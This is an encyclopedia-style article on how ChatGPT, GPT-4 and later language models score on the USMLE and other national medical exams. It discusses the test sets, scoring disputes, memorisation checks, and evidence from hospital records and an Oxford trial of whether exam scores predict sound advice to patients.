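# ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the USMLE and other medical licensing exams

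## The licensing exam and ChatGPT's first scores

The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) is a three-part exam that doctors with an MD degree must pass to get a licence in the United States. In December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, researchers reported that it had scored close to the exam's pass mark on published practice questions. News outlets soon reported that AI had passed the exam. OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, scored well above the pass mark in 2023. Because passing is one of the requirements for treating patients, the scores raised the question of whether patients could safely rely on such a program for medical advice.

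ChatGPT's first scores are out of date because they come from GPT-3.5, the model it launched with. On a commercial set of practice questions for the exam's last part, *Pure Wisdom or Potemkin Villages?* reports 56.9% for GPT-3.5, and 84.7% for GPT-4 on a smaller subset. But the early papers started arguments over which questions count as the USMLE and what counts as a pass, and both bear on every later result.

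### What the exam tests and where the pass mark lies

The Federation of State Medical Boards and the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) own the exam. State medical boards grant the licences, and all of them accept the exam, according to the USMLE programme. Osteopathic doctors, who hold a DO degree instead of an MD, have their own exam, but several thousand osteopathic students also take the USMLE each year. So do many graduates of foreign medical schools who want to practise in the United States.

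The exam has three parts, called Steps. Step 1, usually taken after two years of medical school, covers the basic sciences, especially the mechanisms of disease and treatment. Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (Step 2 CK), usually taken in the fourth year, tests whether candidates can apply clinical knowledge to patients under supervision. Step 3 is for doctors in postgraduate training and covers practice without supervision. According to USMLE's *Test Delivery Software Updates for Step 2 CK and Step 1* (2026), Step 1 has 280 multiple-choice questions and Step 2 CK has 316, and each takes a day. Step 3 takes two days. The USMLE preparation guide lists about 412 multiple-choice questions for it, plus 13 timed computer simulations in which the candidate manages a case.

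Most people who take the exam pass. According to USMLE's *Performance Data*, 93% of first-time candidates from American MD schools passed Step 1 in 2025, and 96% passed Step 3. The Step 1 pass rate for first-time candidates from foreign schools was 75%.

Reports about chatbots usually give the USMLE pass mark as 60%. USMLE's *Scores & Transcripts* says more carefully that candidates typically need to answer about 60% of the items correctly, and that the percentage varies by Step and by form (a particular version of the test). The exam makers fix a level of proficiency in advance, rather than a percentage, and adjust the scores statistically so that a candidate who gets a harder form needs fewer right answers. A candidate with 60% right may therefore pass on one form but fail on an easier one. For Step 3, the simulations also count towards the result. The USMLE programme gives the Step 1 standard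 as 196 on a three-digit scale, although candidates who have taken that Step since 26 January 2022 learn only whether they passed or failed. A committee reviews the standard from time to time, using panels of outside physicians, surveys, trends in candidates' results and data on the precision of the scores.

### The secret exam, the sample items and MedQA

No chatbot in the early studies sat the actual USMLE, because its live questions are kept secret from outside researchers. Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) made this their first point in *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment*. All five worked for the NBME, so they had an interest in the matter and access to statistics that outsiders did not have.

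Researchers could use the sample items, which are practice questions that the programme publishes free on its website. In early 2023 there were 120 for Step 1, 120 for Step 2 CK and 137 for Step 3, all of which had once appeared in real exams. A real exam form has to meet detailed specifications for content and difficulty, but the makers of the sample sets followed a condensed plan with looser control. According to the NBME's statistics, the sample sets for Steps 1 and 2 CK were about as hard as real forms, while the Step 3 set was noticeably easier. About 14% of the sample items include a picture, graph or other non-text material, which ChatGPT could not read at the time.

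The other common source was MedQA, a public dataset. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, assembled 12,723 questions in English, with further sets from mainland China and Taiwan, to test question-answering software. They labelled the English part "USMLE" and described it as a mixture of real and mock exam questions. The websites listed in their appendix are Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio, all commercial or educational preparation sites. They also deleted one wrong option from every English question, leaving four, which makes guessing easier than on a typical five-option question. Yaneva and colleagues found that MedQA contains some official sample items but that the vast majority of its questions come from preparation sites. Nobody has shown that those questions are as hard as the exam's, so there is no pass mark to compare a MedQA score with.

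The best method that Jin and colleagues tried in 2020 got 36.7% of the English questions right. Versions of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, later reached 46% to 50%, and in the last week of December 2022 a Google group reported 67.6% for its model Flan-PaLM.

### ChatGPT on the sample items

The study behind the headlines came from AnsibleHealth, a company that runs an online clinic for chronic lung disease. Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2022) posted *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* as a preprint on 21 December 2022, with ChatGPT listed as an author. According to the preprint server medRxiv, 127 news outlets covered the work. The journal *PLOS Digital Health* published a revised version on 9 February 2023, without ChatGPT as an author (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023, *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*). The two versions differ in their numbers and main claim, and later writers have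 quoted both.

The team started with 376 sample items, discarded those with images or graphs, and gave ChatGPT each of the rest in three formats. In the open-ended format, they removed the answer options and asked, for instance, what the diagnosis would be. In the verbatim format, they copied the multiple-choice question unchanged. In the third format, they added an instruction to justify the choice and explain why the other options were wrong. They started a new chat for every question so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

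Two physicians then graded the answers without seeing each other's marks, and a third settled the 21 items on which they disagreed. An answer was accurate if it matched the official key, inaccurate if it picked a wrong option, and indeterminate if it chose none of the options or cited a lack of information. Generic advice in the open-ended format also counted as indeterminate. Agreement between the first two physicians was nearly perfect for multiple choice and a little lower for open-ended answers.

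The published paper gives two percentages for each test. One leaves the indeterminate responses out of the total, and the other counts them in.

| Format | Step 1 (left out / counted) | Step 2 CK (left out / counted) | Step 3 (left out / counted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 75.0% / 45.4% | 61.5% / 54.1% | 68.8% / 61.5% |
| Verbatim multiple choice | 55.8% / 36.1% | 59.1% / 56.9% | 61.3% / 55.7% |
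| Multiple choice with justification | 64.5% / 41.2% | 52.4% / 49.5% | 65.2% / 59.8% |

For Step 1 in the verbatim format, the percentages correspond to 43 right answers, 34 wrong and 42 indeterminate among 119 items. Excluding the indeterminate answers raises accuracy from 36.1% (43 of 119) to 55.8% (43 of 77).

Reporting indeterminate responses separately has some merit, because a program that declines to answer does less harm than one that answers wrongly, and a single percentage hides the difference. But the real exam marks an unanswered question as wrong, so only the lower figure, which counts indeterminate responses as wrong, is comparable with the pass mark. By that measure, ChatGPT scored below 60% on all three Steps in the verbatim format. It scored above 60% only once in the table, on open-ended Step 3 questions, a format that the multiple-choice exam does not use.

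Kung and colleagues took the pattern as a sign that ChatGPT's failures came more from indecision than from choosing a wrong option. That fits the Step 1 results but not those for Step 3, where the percentages for the verbatim questions work out to 68 right answers, 43 wrong and 11 indeterminate.

The preprint and the published paper give different sizes for the test set. The preprint reports 305 items (93, 99 and 113 for the three Steps). The published paper reports 350, but its counts for the Steps, 119, 102 and 122, add up to 343. A count of 109 for Step 2 CK would bring the total to 350. It would also fit the scores better, since 54.1% and 49.5% are 59 and 54 out of 109, and neither is a whole number of items out of 102. Similarly, the preprint's Step 1 score of 36.1% is possible with 119 items but not with 93. The preprint's percentages were therefore probably already based on the larger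 set.

This may also explain the odd result on Step 1. Yaneva and colleagues counted 27 Step 1 sample items with a picture or other nontext component, which leaves 93 with only text. A set of 119 out of 120 items can hardly have excluded those 27. If questions stayed in the total without their pictures, the missing pictures would explain some of the 42 indeterminate responses. There were few indeterminate responses on the other two Steps, where the item counts (taking 109 for Step 2 CK) are close to the NBME's counts of text-only questions.

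The preprint's claim that "ChatGPT is now comfortably within the passing range" became "ChatGPT now approaches the passing range" in the journal version. Both abstracts included the phrase "at or near the passing threshold for all three exams", which is a generous description of the verbatim Step 1 score however one counts it.

### Concordance and insight

Kung and colleagues also graded the explanations, because they hoped that ChatGPT could help students learn. They counted an explanation as concordant if it supported the answer and did not contradict itself. Overall, 94.6% of responses were concordant. When ChatGPT had to justify its choice, the rate was 99.1% for accurate answers and 85.1% for inaccurate ones, so a student could not have caught most of these errors by looking for contradictions.

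A passage counted as an "insight" if it was valid, was not a repeat, required deduction or outside knowledge, and did more than define a term from the question. The physicians found at least one insight in 88.9% of responses. They also divided the number of insights by the number of answer choices to get a density, which averaged 0.458 for accurate answers and 0.199 for inaccurate ones. Part of that difference comes from the definition, since a passage containing false medicine could not count as valid. No students took part, and the authors left it to later trials to test whether anyone learns from such explanations.

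### A second test, with a commercial question bank

At about the same time, a group centred on Yale ran a similar test. Gilson, Safranek and colleagues (2023), in *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, gave the 15 December 2022 version of ChatGPT the NBME's free questions for Steps 1 and 2 CK. They left out Step 3 and removed questions with images or with answers laid out as tables. ChatGPT got 56 of 87 right on Step 1 (64.4%) and 59 of 102 on Step 2 CK (57.8%). The group scored every response as either correct or incorrect, so no responses were excluded from these percentages.

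The Step 2 CK result is close to the 56.9% that Kung and colleagues reported. The Step 1 result, 64.4%, is 28 points higher than their 36.1%, even though the questions should have been largely the same. Gilson and colleagues considered 64.4% equivalent to a passing score for a third-year medical student. With 87 questions, though, the margin of error is about ten points either way, which is too wide to distinguish a narrow pass from a narrow fail.

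They also drew 100 questions for each Step from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank for exam preparation and one of the sites MedQA's questions came from. ChatGPT scored 44% on Step 1 and 42% on Step 2. AMBOSS rates its questions for difficulty from 1 to 5, and on Step 1 ChatGPT answered 9 of 14 correctly at the easiest level and 0 of 9 at the hardest. Its Step 1 score was at the 30th percentile of AMBOSS's human users. When the researchers added the hints AMBOSS offers to students, the scores rose to 56% and 53%. Without hints, ChatGPT scored 16 to 20 points lower on the AMBOSS questions than on those from the exam's makers, which is good evidence against treating the two kinds of question as interchangeable.

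The explanations were as fluent as those in the other study. Every response to the NBME questions gave a logical justification for its answer, right or wrong. But on Step 1, 93% of correct responses used facts from outside the question, compared with 48% of incorrect ones.

### The exam makers' answer

The American Medical Association titled its coverage of the published paper *ChatGPT passed the USMLE. What does it mean for med ed?*, and trade news sites had run similar headlines in January. The exam's own programme disagreed in a statement on 10 February 2023, the day after the paper appeared in the journal. USMLE (2023) pointed out that MedQA came from an unaffiliated third party and that the practice questions did not represent the full breadth and depth of the exam. The studies had no questions with pictures or heart sounds, and no clinical simulations. The programme was not surprised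 that ChatGPT did well on material that resembles medical knowledge available online. It saw "insufficient evidence" that AI could pass, but said it would not be surprised if AI improved dramatically.

Between 20 February and 19 March 2023, Yaneva and colleagues at the NBME ran their own experiment, giving ChatGPT 3.5 all 377 sample items word for word. For items with pictures, which ChatGPT could not see, they entered only the text. They asked each question three times, each in a new session. Two raters followed the exam's scoring rule, giving credit only when a response named the correct option and no other. They marked missing or multiple answers as wrong.

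On the full set, ChatGPT scored 61% to 64% on Step 1, 68% to 72% on Step 2 CK and 58% to 64% on Step 3. The authors write that it exceeded 60% in every run except one for Step 3, but their detailed results show two Step 3 runs below 60%, at 59.1% and 58.4%. The number falls to one only when they exclude items with nontext parts. The three studies' results on text-only items compare as follows, with the reservation about Step 1 in Kung and colleagues' set.

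| Study | Step 1 | Step 2 CK | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kung and colleagues, indeterminate counted as wrong | 36.1% | 56.9% | 55.7% |
| Gilson and colleagues | 64.4% | 57.8% | not tested |
| Yaneva and colleagues, three runs | 66.7%, 69.9%, 67.7% | 70.4%, 67.6%, 72.2% | 60.5%, 59.7%, 65.3% |

The NBME team marked answers more strictly, yet its scores were the highest of the three studies on every Step. The reason is unclear, though OpenAI may have changed the chatbot between December and February. In criticizing Kung and colleagues, the team cited the journal version but used the preprint's figures and its phrase about the passing range. The criticism also applies to the journal version, because the verbatim scores published there fall below 60% when indeterminate responses are counted as wrong.

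When the same questions were repeated, ChatGPT was right in some runs and wrong in others on 76 of the 377 items, or 20%. The total scores moved by only a few points because the changes largely cancelled out. But a student who asks one of these questions only once could get either a right or a wrong answer, and the authors noted that ChatGPT appeared equally confident in both cases. They advised against promoting it as a learning aid without first stressing the need for expert review.

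Whether ChatGPT answered a question correctly had little relation to the share of real candidates who had done so. The correlation was about 0.2 for Steps 1 and 2 CK and almost zero for Step 3. ChatGPT did worst on practice-based learning, a category that includes biostatistics and research ethics. It answered 32% of those questions correctly, compared with 67% of the others, but there were only 25 of them. It still did far better than chance on questions with missing pictures, and some of its answers described in detail graphs that it had never received. The experiment could not show whether the pictures were unnecessary for those questions or ChatGPT inferred the missing information from similar cases in its training data.

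The NBME authors accepted that ChatGPT's performance was consistent with passing Step 1 and Step 2 CK. The sample sets for those Steps were about as hard as the exam, and ChatGPT averaged 63% on one and 70% on the other over three runs. They did not extend this conclusion to Step 3, because its sample questions were easier than a real form. A score of 58% or 59% on them would probably have meant a score below 60% on the exam in at least two of the three runs. The Step 3 sample also left out the case simulations, which count towards the real result. Even for the first two Steps, they would not say that ChatGPT had passed, since nobody had equated the sample sets to the exam's scale. ChatGPT also performed far below first-time examinees from accredited American MD schools, who score on average about two standard deviations above the passing standard.

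## GPT-4's exam scores and what they measure

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, while the NBME team was still testing the older model. The same month, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 scored more than 20 points above the pass mark. Four of the paper's five authors worked at Microsoft and the fifth at OpenAI.

The team used two sets of official questions. The first was the sample exam, the 376 free items from which Kung and colleagues had drawn their test of ChatGPT. The second was the self-assessments that the NBME sells to candidates for practice. The self-assessments contain 2,173 questions (1,197 for Step 1, 800 for Step 2 CK and 176 for Step 3), so chance affects the overall score much less than it did in the early ChatGPT studies.

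The prompt was deliberately plain. It introduced multiple-choice questions about medical knowledge, gave the question and its options, and ended with the word "Answer" and an opening bracket, after which GPT-4 had to give one letter. The researchers also changed a setting so that the model could produce only the letters of the available options. GPT-4 therefore could not write out any reasoning first or give an indeterminate response, the kind that had lost ChatGPT so many marks on Step 1. The zero-shot prompt included no example questions, while the five-shot prompt first gave five other questions, drawn at random from the same set, with their answers.

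| Questions and prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessments, five-shot | 86.65% | 53.61% |
| Self-assessments, zero-shot | 83.76% | 49.10% |
| Sample exam, five-shot | 86.70% | 58.78% |
| Sample exam, zero-shot | 84.31% | 56.91% |

The paper's introduction calls 86.65% and 86.70% zero-shot scores, and other writers may have copied the mistake. The results tables list them as five-shot.

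GPT-4 scored above 80% on every Step in both question sets, with or without examples in the prompt. Its best zero-shot result was 89.8% on the Step 3 sample questions, which the NBME had found easier than a real form. It scored 81.3% on the Step 3 self-assessments. Differences in difficulty between forms mattered a lot for ChatGPT, but GPT-4 scored far enough above 60% that they hardly affect whether it passes the multiple-choice part of the exam.

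### Questions with missing pictures

About one question in seven referred to a photograph, graph or chart. The version of GPT-4 in this study accepted only text, so the team gave it these questions without the images. With five examples in the prompt, GPT-4 answered 69.8% of them correctly on the self-assessments and 79.6% on the sample exam. On text-only questions, it scored 89.5% and 87.8%.

One of these questions describes a man who has had heartburn for ten years, refers to a photograph of his oesophagus and asks for the most likely cause. GPT-4 chose the correct option, a valve that relaxes too often, without seeing the photograph. When the researchers asked how, it replied that the man's history pointed to acid reflux whatever the picture showed. This reasoning is medically sound, but GPT-4 produced it after giving its answer, so it is not a record of how the model chose the option.

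"Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems" credits logical reasoning and test-taking strategies for GPT-4's correct answers to questions whose images it was not shown. A candidate can often work out the answer from the written history, or rule out options that do not fit it. If someone can answer a question about an endoscopy photograph without seeing it, a right answer is no evidence that they can read such photographs.

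### Calibration

GPT-4 assigns a probability to each answer option before it produces a letter. Nori and colleagues used the probability of the chosen letter as a measure of confidence. To test calibration, they grouped answers with similar probabilities and checked how many in each group were correct. In the group where GPT-4's average probability was 0.96, 93% of its answers were correct. At a similar level of confidence, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time.

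Good calibration could matter more in a clinic than a few extra points of accuracy, because a doctor would know which answers to check. But someone chatting with GPT-4 does not see the probabilities it assigns to its answers. The researchers could measure them only because each answer was a single letter, and they described the calibration of longer answers as an open research problem.

Later work supports the idea under the same restriction. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that return a probability for every option and write no text. Probability and accuracy typically differed by between 0.05 and 0.07 when the task was purely text, and by between 0.11 and 0.17 when it involved images. On text tasks, withholding the less confident half of the answers raised accuracy on the rest from 76–83% to 96–99%. The best of these models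 separated right from wrong options on MedQA almost perfectly. But in assigning emergency patients to a level of urgency, the best model was right 56% of the time, compared with 85% for triage nurses.

### The search for memorised questions

A high score means less if the model has already seen the questions and answers. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so Nori and colleagues looked for contamination by testing the model's output. They gave GPT-4 the first half of each question and asked it to continue. If at least 95% of the continuation matched the real second half, character by character, they counted it as a sign of memorisation.

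GPT-4 reproduced the text with 99% overlap in 17% of cases on SQuAD 2.0, a well-known public set of reading questions, but its overlap never reached 50% on the two USMLE sets.

"Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems" stresses that this result does not show the questions were new to GPT-4. A near-perfect continuation is strong evidence of memorisation, but nobody knows how many memorised questions the method misses. For example, a model could have learned which answer goes with a case without being able to recite the case, or it could have read a paraphrased discussion of the question.

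They also argued that the official material was unlikely to be in the training data because it was behind a paywall. This applies to the self-assessments but not to the free sample exam. The scores are better evidence against memorisation. On Steps 1 and 2, GPT-4's zero-shot results were about three points lower on the free questions than on the paid ones. If it had scored well by memorising the free questions, it should have done better on them, unless they were also harder.

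### Safety tuning and the authors' own limits

OpenAI first trained a base version of GPT-4 to predict text, then tuned it with human feedback to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. "Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems" reports that the base model scored 3 to 5 points higher than the public release, but the gaps in its tables vary more. On the USMLE sets, the base model led by 2 to 6 points when the prompts contained no examples, but by 2 points at most when they contained five. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how the tuned model handled prompts without examples, rather than a loss of medical knowledge. On MedQA, though, the base model's lead stayed at about 5 points with examples.

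The researchers acknowledged that they had not tested GPT-4 on any of Step 3's 13 case simulations. They also had no access to the exam's scoring criteria or recent questions, so they warned that the results might not reflect performance on a live USMLE.

In discussing safety, they saw a "large gap" between doing well on exams and being useful in a clinic. GPT-4 could rank possible diagnoses wrongly, order tests in the wrong sequence, leave out something important or invent facts. The inventions are hard to spot because the model mixes them with correct statements in equally fluent prose. They knew of no error rate for a model that answers any question in any wording, whereas developers can measure one for a program that detects a single type of cancer. GPT-4's advice may also change when a user rephrases the question or when the company updates the model. They called for "extreme caution"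 in high-stakes uses and expected the first practical ones to be low-stakes tasks under expert supervision.

### Medprompt and the ceiling of MedQA

GPT-4 scored 78.9% zero-shot and 81.4% five-shot on the four-option version of MedQA. Its zero-shot score on the original five-option version was 74.7%, so removing one wrong answer raised its score by about four points. Later researchers mostly report scores on the four-option version.

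In November 2023, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, raised the score to 90.2%, the first result above 90%, without retraining GPT-4. Their method, Medprompt, has three parts:

- For each test question, software finds the most similar questions in MedQA's separate training set and places them in the prompt as examples.
- Each example comes with step-by-step reasoning that GPT-4 wrote itself.
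- GPT-4 answers the test question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer counts.

The previous best, 86.5%, belonged to Med-PaLM 2, a Google model with extra medical training. The team hid 20% of each dataset until the end to avoid tailoring the prompt to the test, and GPT-4 did slightly better on the hidden part than on the rest. This guards well against overfitting by the researchers but not against contamination, since the hidden questions could have been in GPT-4's original training data.

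OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024 and trained to reason at length before answering, made most of this elaborate prompting unnecessary. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) found that it scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain prompt, and that adding five examples lowered its score. On the official sample exam it scored between 91.6% and 96.4%, depending on the Step. On the Step 3 self-assessments, however, it scored 80.7%, almost the same as GPT-4 (81.3%) and GPT-4o (80.6%). Since three such different models scored about the same, the limit may be in the questions, perhaps because of missing pictures or faulty answer keys.

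MedQA scores have not risen since. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports 95.8% for GPT-5. In September 2026, *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models, but none from Anthropic and no general-purpose model from Google. Qwen 3.7 Plus and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna tied for the highest score, 94.7%, and even the lowest-scoring model, the small Llama 3.1 8B, reached 67.5%. Google researchers had earlier found wrong labels, missing information and ambiguities in some MedQA questions, so even a model that answers correctly may not be able to gain the last few points.

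Small differences in scores between these papers mean little, because GPT-4o's score on MedQA is about 91% in the GPT-5 paper and 84.4% in the o1-preview paper.

### Exams newer than the models

The most direct way to avoid contamination is to use an exam written after the model was trained. The o1-preview team used Japan's national medical licensing exam of February 2024, which took place after the model's training data ended. On 275 questions in Japanese, without pictures, o1-preview scored 98.2%. Candidates typically need about 80% to pass.

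*Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination* (da Silva, Roeder and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the 2026 edition of ENAMED, a national exam based on Brazilian guidelines. Each model took the exam five times in Portuguese, without web access, with the questions and answer options reordered each time. On the 99 valid questions, GPT-5 averaged 94.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 93.9% and GPT-4o 90.9%. Charcot, a Brazilian medical system whose design is secret, came first with 97.0%, but its lead over GPT-5 was not statistically significant.

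GPT-4o dates from 2024, so it is very unlikely to have trained on these questions, yet it scored higher on them than it had on MedQA in the o1-preview paper. On one question, all ten models in the main comparison gave the same answer, which differed from the provisional key. The exam authority later changed the key to match that answer, but the published scores still count it as wrong.

The results for smaller models are less clear. Siam, Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination*, gave GPT-4o mini the USMLE sample questions, including the pictures, and it scored between 80% and 87% on the three Steps. It scored 73.7% on the Brazilian exam. Siam and colleagues warned that their models might have seen the USMLE questions in training, which could explain the gap, but so could the language, the local guidelines or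 harder questions. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* that raw accuracy depends on both a model's ability and the difficulty of the questions, so equal percentages on two exams need not mean equal ability.

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for contamination in another way, by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. According to a grading model, the two best models reproduced the content, though not necessarily the wording, about a quarter of the time. A model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive options, so this test overstates memorisation, whereas the 2023 search for word-for-word copies probably understated it. On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of those they could not. Familiarity may have raised the scores, but most of the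 correct answers were to questions the models could not reconstruct.

### Taking away the answer options

A multiple-choice exam also always displays the right answer, a problem that new questions do not solve. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, collected more than 38,000 questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists, and altered about two thirds of them to remove cues.

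Some of the original questions listed several statements and offered combinations of them as options. In the altered version, the model had to name all the true statements. Other questions included options such as "answers C and D are correct". The team deleted these options and asked the model to mark every correct answer. In another group, the team replaced the right answer with "None of the answers is correct". The team made the remaining questions open-ended.

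The best of the 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 77.3% on the original questions and 47.0% on the altered ones that still had fixed answers. It averaged 63.1% on the open-ended questions, but that figure is probably too high because another AI model did the grading. In a check of 743 answers, the grading model accepted 270, while medical experts accepted 220.

The 30-point drop reflects more than the models' reliance on cues, because the altered questions are also harder to guess. A guesser has a one-in-five chance of picking the right answer from five options, but only a one-in-31 chance of naming the exact set of true statements out of five. Doctors would presumably lose marks on the altered questions too. One small medical model, MediPhi, improved on the Polish exams because it tended to choose "None of the answers is correct" whenever that option was offered. Contamination does not explain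 the drop well either, as the team found no less evidence of exposure to the 2026 exams than to the 2015 exams. The researchers did not test the leading commercial models.

Nananukul and Kejriwal ran a simpler comparison on newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. They kept the wording of questions from MedQA and two similar sets but hid the answer choices. Mean accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least 24 points. The two models trained specifically for medicine, MedGemma 4B and 27B, lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 points.

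They concluded that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score reflects the ability to use the options, either by eliminating implausible ones or by recognising the right one. The evidence that removing the options lowers scores is convincing, since nothing else about the questions changed, but the size of the effect is less certain. Many exam questions ask which of the following is most likely, and without the list they may have several defensible answers. The grader accepted only answers that matched the key, so some of those marked wrong may have been medically sound.

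## Whether exam scores predict good advice to patients

Exam questions include every fact a candidate needs and list the possible answers, but patients' questions do neither. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache may not mention how suddenly it began, because they don't know that this matters. The chatbot has to find this out, and the patient then has to understand the advice and decide whether to follow it. Nananukul and Kejriwal hid the answer options, which removes only one of these differences.

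*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a problem that psychologists have long faced. Psychologists cannot measure depression directly, so they infer it from a questionnaire and check the questionnaire against outside evidence, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is taken to measure. When it is low, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading", according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks.

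Researchers have compared doctors' USMLE scores with their long-term professional success to see whether the scores predict it. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the exam serves the same purpose for a model. A medical student who passes has usually also spent years around patients, so passing can indicate skills the exam does not test, but a model can pass without those skills.

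The usual reply is that a model needs medical knowledge to give good advice, even if knowledge alone is not enough. A model that does not know the signs of a blood clot in the lung cannot warn anyone about one, so a low score is a good reason to reject it. *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* (2026) largely accepts this, recommending benchmarks for finding candidate models but not for justifying their use on patients. It adds that some health AI systems with modest benchmark scores have brought real clinical benefits, so rejecting models with low scores can exclude useful ones. Evidence is needed to settle whether a higher score goes with better advice, and whether it still does among models that all score above 90%.

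### MedQA against hospital records

Alaa and colleagues tried to check MedQA against real cases. They took questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis. For each question, they found ten cases at a large academic medical center in which a physician had written the same drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan. If MedQA measures usable knowledge, a model that answers a question correctly should also do well on the ten matching cases.

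| Model | MedQA | Hospital cases | Hospital cases matching questions it got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

The models' ranking on MedQA is largely unrelated to their ranking on hospital cases. The correlation between the first two columns is about zero (−0.06), although seven models are too few to estimate it well. GPT-4's position is also hard to interpret because it often gave no answer on the hospital notes.

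The last column is more favourable to MedQA than the paper suggests. Alaa and colleagues write that a correct exam answer improved the odds on real cases only a little. That is true of GPT-4, but Orpomed got 38% of the cases right when it had answered the matching question correctly, and its overall figure of 24% implies only about 10% when it had not. So for some models, the answer to an exam question did help predict performance on a similar patient, even though total scores did not show which model was better.

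The matching was crude, as the authors acknowledge, since two patients who take the same drug may have little else in common. Hospital notes also mention far more medical concepts than MedQA's vignettes do, including many that are irrelevant to the decision, and a disproportionate share of MedQA's questions are about diagnosis rather than treatment. The experiment is best read as showing that hospitals could test benchmarks this way.

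Like MedQA, many other medical benchmarks have gaps. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) audited 56 medical benchmarks and found that 25 did not build safety or fairness into their design and 19 scored only one dimension, such as accuracy.

### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested LLMs using information from members of the public rather than hospital notes written by physicians. The team, based mainly at Oxford, registered its trial plan in advance and recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024.

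Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill in everyday life, with conditions from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right disposition, or course of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering, and the team combined their lists into an answer key. The scenarios included irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history so that participants had to work out what mattered.

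Participants treated each scenario as their own, chose a disposition and named the conditions behind their choice. The team randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, one running on GPT-4o, one on Llama 3 and one on Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's. Each group gave 600 responses, at most two per person. A response counted as correct on conditions if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list.

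The team also gave the models the full text of each scenario with no person in between, much as an exam would.

| Model | Names a relevant condition, alone | Mentions one in conversation with a participant | Correct disposition, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

When given the full text, GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time. In conversation, it mentioned one 65.7% of the time, and participants listed one in fewer than 34.5% of responses, whichever model they used. The rate therefore fell by about 29 points before GPT-4o gave its advice, and by at least another 31 between the advice and the participant's answer.

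The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), and it also did better on the more serious "red flag" conditions. Fewer than 34.5% of the chatbot users' responses named a relevant condition, so that ratio puts the control group below about 48%, which means most responses in both groups failed to name one.

Chatbot users chose the right disposition, meaning how urgently to seek care, in fewer than 44.2% of responses, which was not significantly different from the control group. Participants overall were right 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models were not very good at this even when tested without users. Llama 3 named a relevant condition almost every time but chose the right disposition less than half the time. This suggests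 that recognising an illness, which is all that many exam questions test, is partly a separate skill from judging how quickly someone needs care.

### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Several participants asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the answers they could get. One participant withheld information on purpose to test the model's suggestions.

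The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the participant provided more details. In two others, it focused on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, the model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. In the most dangerous case, two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

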